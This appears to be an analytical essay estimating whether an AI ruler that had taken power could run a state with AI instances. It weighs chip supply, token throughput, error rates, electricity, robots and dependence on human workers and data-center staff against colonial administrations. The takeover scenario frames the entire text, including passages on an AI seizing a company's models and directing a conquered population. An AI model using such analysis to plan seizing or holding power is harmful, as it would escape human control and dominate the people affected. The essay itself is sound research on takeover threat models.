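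A million copies is far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, but their speed would make up much of the difference. Running nonstop at 50 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock, or 150 million working eight-hour days.

A million copies is also not an extreme number by the standards of 2025. Dean assumes each copy writes 500 words a second, so a million of them would write about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI. He expected the largest companies to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents each by then, and 6 per cent of that is about a million, or twice what OpenAI used to run its models. Each chip would therefore need to produce only about 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's did. His forecast of the number of chips worldwide has also been fairly accurate so far. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents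 for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted 15 million or more in January.

The chips can very likely produce 58 trillion tokens a day, but the forecast also makes a more demanding assumption about how much work each token does. Dean gets to 150 million digital workers by assuming that a token from a superintelligent AI does at least as much as a token of human thought. If the copies instead needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on the METR tasks, 58 trillion a day would support only 7 to 72 million.

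### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate in its original unit, because converting between them requires knowing how many tokens correspond to a day of an official's work. The three rows for digital workers all describe the same OpenAI chips.

| Source and method | Chips | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens at thinking speed | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Digital workers | 80 million |
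| Epoch AI, tokens on METR tasks | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Digital workers | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, both rates combined | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Digital workers | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, brain | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | Brains running continuously | About 100,000 |
| 01.me | The world's, early 2026 | AI employees, before allowing for speed | 6.8 million |
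| Epoch AI, memory, frontier models | The world's memory shipments, 2025 to 2027 | Concurrent agents | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The world's memory shipments, 2025 to 2027 | Concurrent agents | 1.9 billion |
| Dean, memory bandwidth | 6 per cent of a leading company's, end of 2027 | Copies at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
| Karnofsky, training compute | One developer's, at the first human-level AI | Copies running for a year | Several hundred million |
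| Forethought, brain | AI companies', 2030 | Copies | 1 to 10 billion |

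## Converting AI instances into officials

Even the lowest estimate of AI instances far exceeds the supervisory staff of past empires. British India's five senior services had 3,220 officers in 1932, including Indians, and the 33 African colonies had 3,106 European administrators. Epoch AI's brain-based estimate, which covers only the chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025, is about 100,000 instances, about sixteen times the two staffs combined. Epoch AI's memory-based range for the whole world starts at 33 million, more than 5,000 times the combined staffs.

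A modern state has more supervisory posts, perhaps 50,000 in a rich country of 50 million people, but 100,000 instances would be enough for those too.

It is unclear whether an instance could do a district officer's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents, found that their use of agents grew for every kind of research work between January and August 2026. But high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Much of a district officer's work involved similar decisions, such as which chief to back or whether to leave a tax uncollected in a bad year. The supervisory posts need the fewest instances, but they may be among the last that instances can fill well.

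### The desk work of one country

The operating posts need far more instances. The reference country has somewhere between 0.8 and 2.4 million desk posts, and the best estimate is 1.5 million. Assuming 2 million, half of all its full-time public posts, errs on the side of needing more AI:

- 2 million posts × 40 hours = 80 million hours of work a week
- 80 million hours ÷ 168 hours = about 480,000 agents running without a break

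Each agent covers 4.2 posts. The 480,000 agents are under 2 per cent of 33 million, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2027.

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the work can be done at any hour, which is true of processing tax returns but not of answering telephone calls. If all 80 million hours of work had to be done within the same 40 office hours, the country would need 2 million agents at once, or 6 per cent of the low figure.

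The world has about 8.3 billion people, 166 times as many as the reference country. Giving all of them the same amount of government would take nearly 80 million agents, well above the lower end of the 33 to 171 million range. It would also take most or all of the AI hardware on earth.

Poorer states employ far fewer officials, so that figure is too high for the governments that exist now. About 3.5 billion people work worldwide. If 11 per cent of them are public employees, as the ILO estimates, and the same share of public employees hold desk posts as in the reference country, the world has about 175 million such posts. Filling them would take about 42 million agents.

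The factor of 4.2 doesn't apply to digital workers, which are already counted in eight-hour days, so the 7 million that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI could fill roughly 7 million posts, not 29 million. (Chips also run at weekends, which would justify multiplying by 1.4, but the rest of the 4.2 comes from working day and night, and the estimate already includes that.)

Seven million digital workers would be 3.5 times the number needed to fill the reference country's 2 million desk posts. But the bottom of Epoch AI's interval is 400,000 workers, which would fill only about a fifth of those posts. The 100,000 brains would also fill about a fifth, because they run continuously and so would cover 420,000 posts. On the most pessimistic estimates, one company's chips in 2025 could not have staffed the desks of a single medium-sized country, even if the AI had been good enough.

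### Whether an agent's hour is worth an official's

This arithmetic assumes that an hour of an agent's work gets as much done as an hour of an official's. OpenAI's own figures suggest it usually doesn't. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the hours were equal, the organisation would have been doing the work of about four times its staff. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and it expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

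The agents also needed help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks where the agents failed even with help.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI can do without help. METR has a set of over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while it records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance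 of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Even 80 per cent would be a poor standard for a pensions office, which would get one case in five wrong. The usable length of task shrinks quickly as the standard rises. If we extend a curve of the same shape through those two points, the model would reach 90 per cent on tasks of about seven minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about seven seconds. The seven seconds shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

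Newer models score higher, but their scores are less certain. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's time horizons understate AI's ability to do office work in one respect. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much government work has this form, because one person's benefit claim has little to do with the next person's. An AI could do a clerk's weekly work without a 40-hour horizon if it could reliably handle a single claim.

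In most other respects, METR's time horizons probably overstate how well AI would do an official's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole. The people it times are also new to the task, so they are slower than an official who has handled the same tax for ten years. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. An official's mistake can do more harm than code that fails a test, which a programmer can fix and rerun. Wrongly stopping a pension, for example, may leave someone without rent money.

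### Tests on real work

Some recent tests give AI models work that people are paid to do. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models in a later test, which included their successors, met the standard for an employee either (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

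An AI that scores 65 per cent can't necessarily do 65 per cent of the job, because somebody still has to check its work. If a report has good charts but the wrong conclusion, finding that error can take nearly as long as writing the report.

The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter test. It counts a project as done only if human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as that of the freelancer who originally did it. Claude Fable 5 has the best result so far, with 15.8 per cent of projects done, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the 240 projects include much architecture, animation and product design, which few civil servants do, so the result probably understates what AI could do in a tax office.

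The test closest to a clerk's job is OSWorld 2.0, in which an AI operates ordinary computer programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task. These are the company's own figures, and the times come from a simulation. OpenAI also says the model can fill in online forms and update customer records, which is much of what a registry does. A registry that got a quarter of its entries wrong would soon be useless, so at this level of accuracy somebody would have to check every entry.

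### AI in government offices

Most of the evidence from government is about AI that assists officials. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for documents and email, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time. If the same saving held across 2 million desk posts, it would free the equivalent of nearly 120,000 of them, and the other 1.88 million would still need people.

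Even the 6 per cent may be too high, because it is based on self-reports. The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of Copilot with 1,000 licences at about the same time. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found no firm evidence that the reported time savings had made the department more productive.

A failure in Australia shows what can go wrong when fewer people check the work. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a government report it had written with the help of a language model. The department that commissioned the report had already published it when an academic noticed that it cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

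The other failure came from a simple formula rather than AI. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, estimated benefit recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and sent out debt notices with little human review. The formula was wrong for anyone whose earnings varied during the year. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. Staffing did not limit how many notices the government could send, and the system issued wrong ones faster than people could contest them.

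This evidence does not rule out AI running a government office. The Copilot trials used 2024 models, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, and tested AI only as an assistant. But they also provide no example of a ministry that replaced its clerks with AI instances that decided cases on their own.

### How errors multiply the instances

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, each of which would take an official an hour. An AI instance works at the same pace but gets only 80 per cent right, so 200 decisions are wrong. To reduce errors, the ruler has a second instance redo each claim and compare the answers. It flags 150 of the 200 wrong decisions, but also 80 of the 800 right ones. Three more instances then study each of the 230 flagged claims and settle 90 per cent correctly. 100 claimants appeal, and each appeal takes ten hours because an instance has to collect new evidence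 and write out its reasons.

| Step | Cases | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recheck by a second instance | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged claims, studied by three instances | 230 | 690 |
| Appeals, at ten hours each | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 3,690 |

The office now needs about 3.7 agent-hours for each hour of an official's work. Before the appeals, 73 decisions are still wrong. The second instance missed 50 of these, and the panels of three got the other 23 wrong.

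The rates in this example are invented, and 3.7 probably overstates the difference from a human office, because officials make mistakes too and the 2 million desk posts already include people who check files and hear appeals. A multiplier of two or three might be fairer, but 3.7 is useful for testing how robust the earlier estimates are to error.

| Desk posts to fill | Posts | Agents, at one hour for one | Agents, at 3.7 hours for one |
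|---|---|---|---|
| Reference country | 2 million | 480,000 | 1.8 million |
| World, with today's number of officials | 175 million | 42 million | 155 million |
| World, governed like the reference country | 332 million | Nearly 80 million | 290 million |

If the ruler controls all the world's chips, the multiplier makes little difference for one country, because even 1.8 million agents are only about 5 per cent of the low end of Epoch AI's range. It matters much more if the ruler controls only one company's chips. In 2025 OpenAI ran its models on about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the same share of Epoch AI's range would be between 1 and 5 million agents. With a multiplier of 1, the reference country would need fewer than half a million agents, but with a multiplier of 3.7 it might need more than the company could run.

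For the whole world, the multiplier raises the number of AI instances needed from within Epoch AI's range to far above it, unless people in poor countries continue to get as little government as they do now.

### Checks that miss the same mistakes

In the example, the second instance catches three-quarters of the errors. It could do so only if it tended to make different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks close to its time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again can help with the tasks where results vary, but not with those it always fails.

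A different company's model may not help much either. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* tested how well agents apply a company's written policies, a task much like applying benefit rules. When two models from different companies both failed a task, they made at least one identical mistake in 71 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 30 per cent. Toloka sells AI testing, so the result needs independent confirmation.

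The checker may also be too generous. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of people on the Remote Labor Index. The AI judges ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was faulty. To see the fault, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which current agents are especially bad at using.

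If the second instance in the benefits office caught only 50 of the 200 wrong decisions, it would flag 130 claims instead of 230. The panels of three would take 390 hours instead of 690, so the office would look more efficient. But 163 decisions would still be wrong before appeals, more than double the earlier number, and adding more instances of the same kind would barely reduce that.

The office could send the difficult cases to human officials. If they spent an hour on each of the 230 flagged claims, the office would need 23 per cent of its original staff. Across 2 million desk posts, that is 460,000 people, nearly three times the number of Europeans, including children, counted in India by the 1921 census. A conqueror with few people of his own would have to fill these posts with native officials. Errors therefore matter more for the number of people the ruler still needs than for the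 number of chips.

A ruler could also accept the errors. A conqueror doesn't have to hear appeals, and without appeals or any rechecking, the multiplier falls back to one. The errors would then mostly harm his subjects, but they would also harm him. Tax assessments lose revenue when they are too low and make enemies when they are too high, and without appeals he would have trouble finding out which was happening.

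### How fast reliability is improving

The main reply is that this evidence dates quickly. When the Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 completed more than six times as many. In an earlier test, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed all his tasks. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65 per cent on a larger set of tasks. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too big to dismiss.

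Agents are getting faster as well as more accurate. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes a task. Dividing the time by the success rate gives 114 minutes of agent time for each task done correctly. GPT-6 Astra needs 55 minutes. If the same held for office work, the ruler would need about half as many agents.

The pace may be increasing. METR examined Anthropic's internal data on site from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding. Readers have to take much of the report on trust, because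 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

More hardware would also make up for a lot of error. Li calculated that capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate one year of growth would more than cover a multiplier of 3.7.

But these trends mostly concern tasks that are easy to mark as right or wrong, and METR warns that its result for Anthropic may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work has been much slower. He writes that the length of task AI could handle at 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is weak evidence about tax offices, because four months is a short period and research is harder to automate than most clerical work. It is a better guide to investigations, negotiations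 and other work where the official first has to find out what the problem is.

The first cases AI instances can decide without help are likely to be routine claims that take a few minutes and have a checkable answer. These claims probably make up a large share of the caseload but a smaller share of officials' time, because officials spend much of it on cases that don't fit the standard form.

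## Checking whether chips, electricity or physical work would be the next limit

Even if AI instances could decide most routine cases reliably, a ruler would still need chips to run them, electricity for the chips, and people or robots for physical work. In a country of 50 million people, physical work would be by far the tightest limit. Chips could also run short, mainly because the ruler would hold only part of the world's stock and would want it for other things too. The AI's desk work for one country would use little electricity, but it would stop immediately if the power failed.

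### Who controls the chips

The largest estimates of AI instances cover every AI chip in the world, and no AI company has more than a fraction of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mostly on how long buyers take to install chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The three companies probably had fewer than 4 million between them.

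The total is probably still under half after adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The rest runs smaller companies' models, image generators, biology software and the systems that determine what people see on Instagram.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the most AI chips in December 2025, with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. On these figures, the leading company had roughly a tenth of the world's working AI chips.

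A ruler could also use chips without controlling them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An AI that took over OpenAI's models would still depend on those companies, which could switch the machines off. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A ruler anywhere else would probably be governing through machines in another country.

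One company could hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute in a few years. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. The cost would probably slow them down before then. The world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI hardware and buildings, and once the leading companies had taken most of the existing supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute.

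### A tenth of a tenth

A ruler would also have to divide its chips between administration and other uses, much as OpenAI divides its chips between research and customers. The ruler would need chips for research, and perhaps for fighting a war and keeping an economy running.

If it holds a tenth of the world's chips, about as much as OpenAI, and gives a tenth of those to administration, administration gets 1 per cent of the world total. If all the world's chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, that share would run between 330,000 and 1.7 million. The table compares this with the number of agents that different jobs need. Where a supervisory job has a range, the low figure assumes that one agent-hour does the work of one official's hour, and the high figure allows 3.7 agent-hours to cover rechecks and appeals.

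| Job | Agents needed | Share covered by 330,000 | Share covered by 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference country: 50,000 supervisory posts | 12,000 to 44,000 | All | All |
| Reference country: one inspector for every 20 officials | 48,000 to 176,000 | All | All |
| Reference country: 2 million desk posts, one hour for one | 480,000 | 69% | All |
| Reference country: 2 million desk posts, 3.7 hours for one | 1.8 million | 18% | 95% |
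| World, today's number of officials, one hour for one | 42 million | 0.8% | 4% |
| World, today's number of officials, 3.7 hours for one | 155 million | 0.2% | 1% |

So 1 per cent of the chips could run enough AIs to supervise and inspect a whole modern state, but might not run enough to do its paperwork. A ruler without enough chips for the paperwork would keep native clerks and put AI inspectors over them.

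For one country, the ruler would fall short only if it valued other uses of its chips more. Even on the least favourable figures, it could staff every desk by giving administration a little over half of its chips instead of a tenth. For the whole world, reallocating chips would not be enough. A tenth of the chips could run 3 to 17 million agents, so even if the ruler gave up all its other projects, it would be well short of 42 million.

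### What the chips could be doing instead

Old chips have become more expensive to rent, which suggests that chips are scarce, since rents would otherwise fall as better chips arrived. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, reports that an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the price of chip time rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

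Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the shortage by comparing the number of tokens the world's chips could generate with the number people want. It estimates supply from the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

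Answering a request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips read the whole request at once, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do it. In the second, called decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For every token, they have to fetch the AI model, about 500 gigabytes, and the stored text of each conversation from memory, so memory speed is the limit. The estimate uses either the arithmetic time or the fetching time, whichever is longer.

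Fetching the model takes as long for one user as for hundreds, so serving many users together is more efficient. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the total output of a rack of 72 chips keeps rising until the rack serves about 870 users at once. With requests of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 users, because longer texts use much more of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

Epoch AI also allows for two common shortcuts. The chips can start reading the next requests while they wait for memory, and a small model can predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single step. Epoch AI then compared its estimates with 111 real tests. They fit best when it assumed that chips achieve about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

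The answer depends mostly on the length of the requests:

- 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens
- 6 billion for requests of 25,000
- 500 million for requests of 128,000

All three assume answers of 1,000 tokens. A government that mostly answered short letters could therefore get about forty times as much writing from its chips as one that had to read a thick file for each case.

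Nobody knows the demand, so Epoch AI used several rough indicators. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second and all providers together about 5 billion, including tokens that the models only read. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing only 3.4-fold. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would want the models to write between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the top of that range, the chips could not keep up if the requests were long.

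The comparison is weaker on the demand side. A tenfold rise in tokens would require far less than ten times the hardware if most of the new tokens came from small, cheap models, and nobody outside the companies knows how many do. The supply figure for long requests is probably too low for agents, because the calculation assumes the chips read all 128,000 tokens afresh each time, whereas an agent keeps most of its text in the cache. But the leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would produce fewer tokens when running them.

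Six months later, supply looked better. Agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than arithmetic capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 and attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 73 per cent of the world's agent capacity but only half of its arithmetic capacity.

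That was probably an unusually good year. The GB300 serves eight times as many agents per chip as the H200, but Nvidia's next platform should serve only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which also suggests total capacity will grow more slowly.

Growth of 3.3 times a year would still let a ruler with 1 per cent of the chips go from covering 18 per cent of the reference country's desk work, with rechecks and appeals, to covering all of it in about a year and a half. But if demand from everyone else kept growing tenfold, each chip used in the tax office would mean giving up increasingly valuable work elsewhere.

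Token prices give a rough idea of what the ruler would give up. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. That buys about 5 million written tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. At that rate, a digital worker would cost about $50 to $480 a day on Opus 4.7 and about $10 to $100 on Kimi K2.6.

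A clerk in a rich country probably costs an employer around $200 a day, and a clerk in a poor one a small fraction of that. So a ruler of a rich country would often save money by replacing clerks with AI, if it were good enough. A ruler of a poor country might keep the clerks because the chips would earn more in another use.

### The factories behind the chips

Growth in the supply of AI chips depends on a few factories and the people who work in them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC then joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that chipmakers need to print the finest circuits.

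The scarcest input has changed from year to year. CNAS names packaging as the limit in 2023, electricity as the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026. Epoch AI, which looked only at chip components, found that four companies took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and over 90 per cent of the advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced processors. AI companies seemed to have plenty of room to buy more processors, because phone makers were using most of them and could be outbid.

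That spare capacity ran out sooner than one would expect from the 12 per cent figure, because the newest AI chips all need the same production lines. TSMC's most heavily used advanced lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and around 100 per cent by the end of the year, and the company put off maintenance to keep them running. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027, and the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

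CNAS and chipmakers both have reasons to stress the shortage, since CNAS argues for limiting chip exports to China and chipmakers like to tell investors that demand is enormous. But rising chip rental prices are also evidence of a shortage.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel expects ASML's machines to be the main limit by 2030. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

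A ruler could not get around these limits by running more AI instances. The instances might design a better chip, but somebody would still have to build the factory and install the machines. If TSMC's staff stopped work, deliveries would stop within about four months, since processors leave the factory roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. The ruler could go on governing for years with the chips already in data centers, but could no longer add hardware to try to make up for unreliable AI.

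### Electricity and a government in one building

Electricity would be the limit if finished chips sat unused for lack of power. Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025, but by early 2026 OpenAI's executives said they were shorter on chips than on power. Patel expects that expanding the US power supply will not be a problem.

By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. Running AI agents to do one country's desk work would take a small part of that. Epoch AI calculates that, for long requests, 3.4 million chips write 500 million tokens a second. If each agent writes 35 tokens a second, one chip can run about four agents, so the reference country's 480,000 agents would need about 115,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts. Doubling that for cooling and other equipment, a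 cautious guess, gives a total of about 230 megawatts. Rechecks and appeals would raise the totals to 430,000 chips and about 860 megawatts.

Electricity would not be the next limit for a single country. AI officials would add less than 3 per cent to the electricity use of a country like Spain, which has nearly 50 million people and uses an average of nearly 30,000 megawatts. For comparison, OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

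The low power requirement also means that the whole administration would fit in one or two large data centers. 115,000 of these chips have about as much computing power as 270,000 H100s. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI built and Anthropic has agreed to rent, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Project Rainier, an Amazon site in Indiana, had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, so two sites of that size could hold the larger version, which includes rechecks and appeals.

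A colonial administration was much more spread out. If a district officer died of fever or a mob burned down his office, the next district carried on. If the AI copies working as tax assessors, registrars and pensions clerks all ran in one building, a fire there or a failure of the local grid could stop them all at once. The ruler could keep copies of the model elsewhere, but would need spare chips to run them. Keeping enough spares to replace the whole building would double the hardware, and with fewer the ruler would have to choose which offices to close after a failure.

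Data centers also need people every day to replace failed parts and repair the cooling. An AI instance may be able to work out which part has failed, but it can't physically replace the part.

### Robots and the physical posts

The best estimate is that about 2.5 million of the reference country's 4 million full-time posts require physical presence. More AI instances would not lay railway track, turn a patient in bed or check under a bridge for cracks. At present, nearly all schools, hospitals and railways would have to close if people stopped coming to work, even if AI fully staffed every office, so physical work would be the binding constraint.

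The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025. That is twice the number of physical posts in the reference country, but hardly any of these robots could fill one, because most are programmable arms that weld, lift or pack things in factories laid out around them.

Even in factories, people far outnumber robots. According to IFR's *Press Releases*, Western European manufacturers had 267 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024. North America had 204 and Asia 131. If public services had as many robots per worker as Western European manufacturers, the 2.5 million workers would have about 67,000 robots.

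Robots that work outside factories are a better comparison. IFR calls them professional service robots. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, such as carts that carry goods around a warehouse or supplies around a hospital. Wiley Industry News' *Global boom in service robots* (2025) lists hospitality, cleaning and medicine as the other main uses. Sales of medical robots rose 91 per cent in 2024, but only to about 16,700.

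Each of these machines does a narrow job. A hospital could use them to move linen, scrub corridors and disinfect empty rooms, which would reduce the work of porters and cleaners. It would still need people to wash patients and notice when a patient looks worse than the day before.

Suppose that every service robot could replace one public worker, which is a very generous assumption. Replacing the reference country's public workers would then take ten years of the world's entire production at the 2025 rate, or almost six if production kept growing by 24 per cent a year. Robots can work nights, so a hospital might need fewer robots than workers, but schools all need their teachers during the same hours.

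Humanoid robots, which have arms and legs and can in principle use stairs, doors and tools made for people, could fill a much wider range of posts. IFR has no count of them yet and is only now asking manufacturers to take part in a survey. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that they are moving past the prototype stage but are under pressure to prove they are efficient in real workplaces. So there is little reason yet to expect a humanoid robot to be able to work a nurse's shift.

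AI could speed this up. A better control program would improve every compatible robot as soon as it was installed, and some robots may be limited more by their software than by their motors. But somebody still has to build, deliver and repair each robot, and the world spends far less on robots than on AI. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a record year of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, about a sixtieth of what companies were spending on AI hardware and buildings in 2026. Physical work would be a weaker limit if shipments of general-purpose robots reached millions a year and the robots worked whole shifts in hospitals and on building sites without an attendant.

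### People who take orders from an AI

Until then, an AI ruler could get physical work done by giving people instructions. Software at ride-hailing companies already assigns jobs to drivers and helps decide which drivers can keep working. An AI could similarly direct a road crew by telling it where to dig and checking photographs of the result. A care assistant with a camera and an earpiece could follow an AI's instructions to change a dressing that would otherwise need a nurse.

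This would let a ruler replace some skilled workers with less skilled ones, and might reduce the total number needed. But even if it doubled what each worker could do, which seems optimistic for teaching or nursing, the reference country would still need 1.25 million people. An AI ruler would have no people of its own to send, so almost all of these workers would have to come from the conquered society.

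So an AI ruler might dismiss native officials but still depend on native labour. Under colonial rule, clerks and chiefs passed on orders and softened or blocked some of them. Without these intermediaries, workers would take their orders directly from the ruler.

That might give the ruler more control over what people were told to do, but not necessarily over what they did. A postman can throw away letters, and a road crew can photograph the one stretch it has repaired. The ruler could compare reports and put up cameras, though people would have to install and maintain those too.

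The AI might also want to keep some native supervisors because workers may obey them more readily. Nurses, for example, may work harder for a matron they respect than for an AI speaking through an earpiece. Colonial governments kept chiefs partly because people obeyed them, and an AI that needed over a million people to turn up every morning would have the same reason to keep foremen and head teachers.

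Even a ruler who wanted only taxes and order would need police, and people to keep the power stations and data centers running. A nurses' strike would close hospital wards, but a strike by the much smaller data center workforce could shut down the tax office, the courts and the pensions office together.

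## Checking whether coordination would be the next limit

An AI ruler with enough computing power to staff every office could still govern badly if the offices contradicted one another. When a married man dies, for example, the civil registry has to record his death, the pensions office has to stop his pension and start his widow's, the tax office has to close his account, and the land registry has to transfer his field. If one office works from an old record, the widow may get a tax bill in her husband's name or no pension.

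An administration has to coordinate at least five things:

- **Decisions.** Two people with the same claim should get the same answer, whichever AI instance handles it.
- **Records.** Every office needs the current version, and two instances must not change the same entry at once.
- **Conflicts between offices.** If the roads ministry wants a field that the water ministry needs for a reservoir, somebody has to choose.
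- **Changes of policy.** When a benefit rule changes, every instance has to switch on the same day and treat unfinished cases alike.
- **Checking.** Somebody has to find mistakes, preferably somebody who would not have made them.

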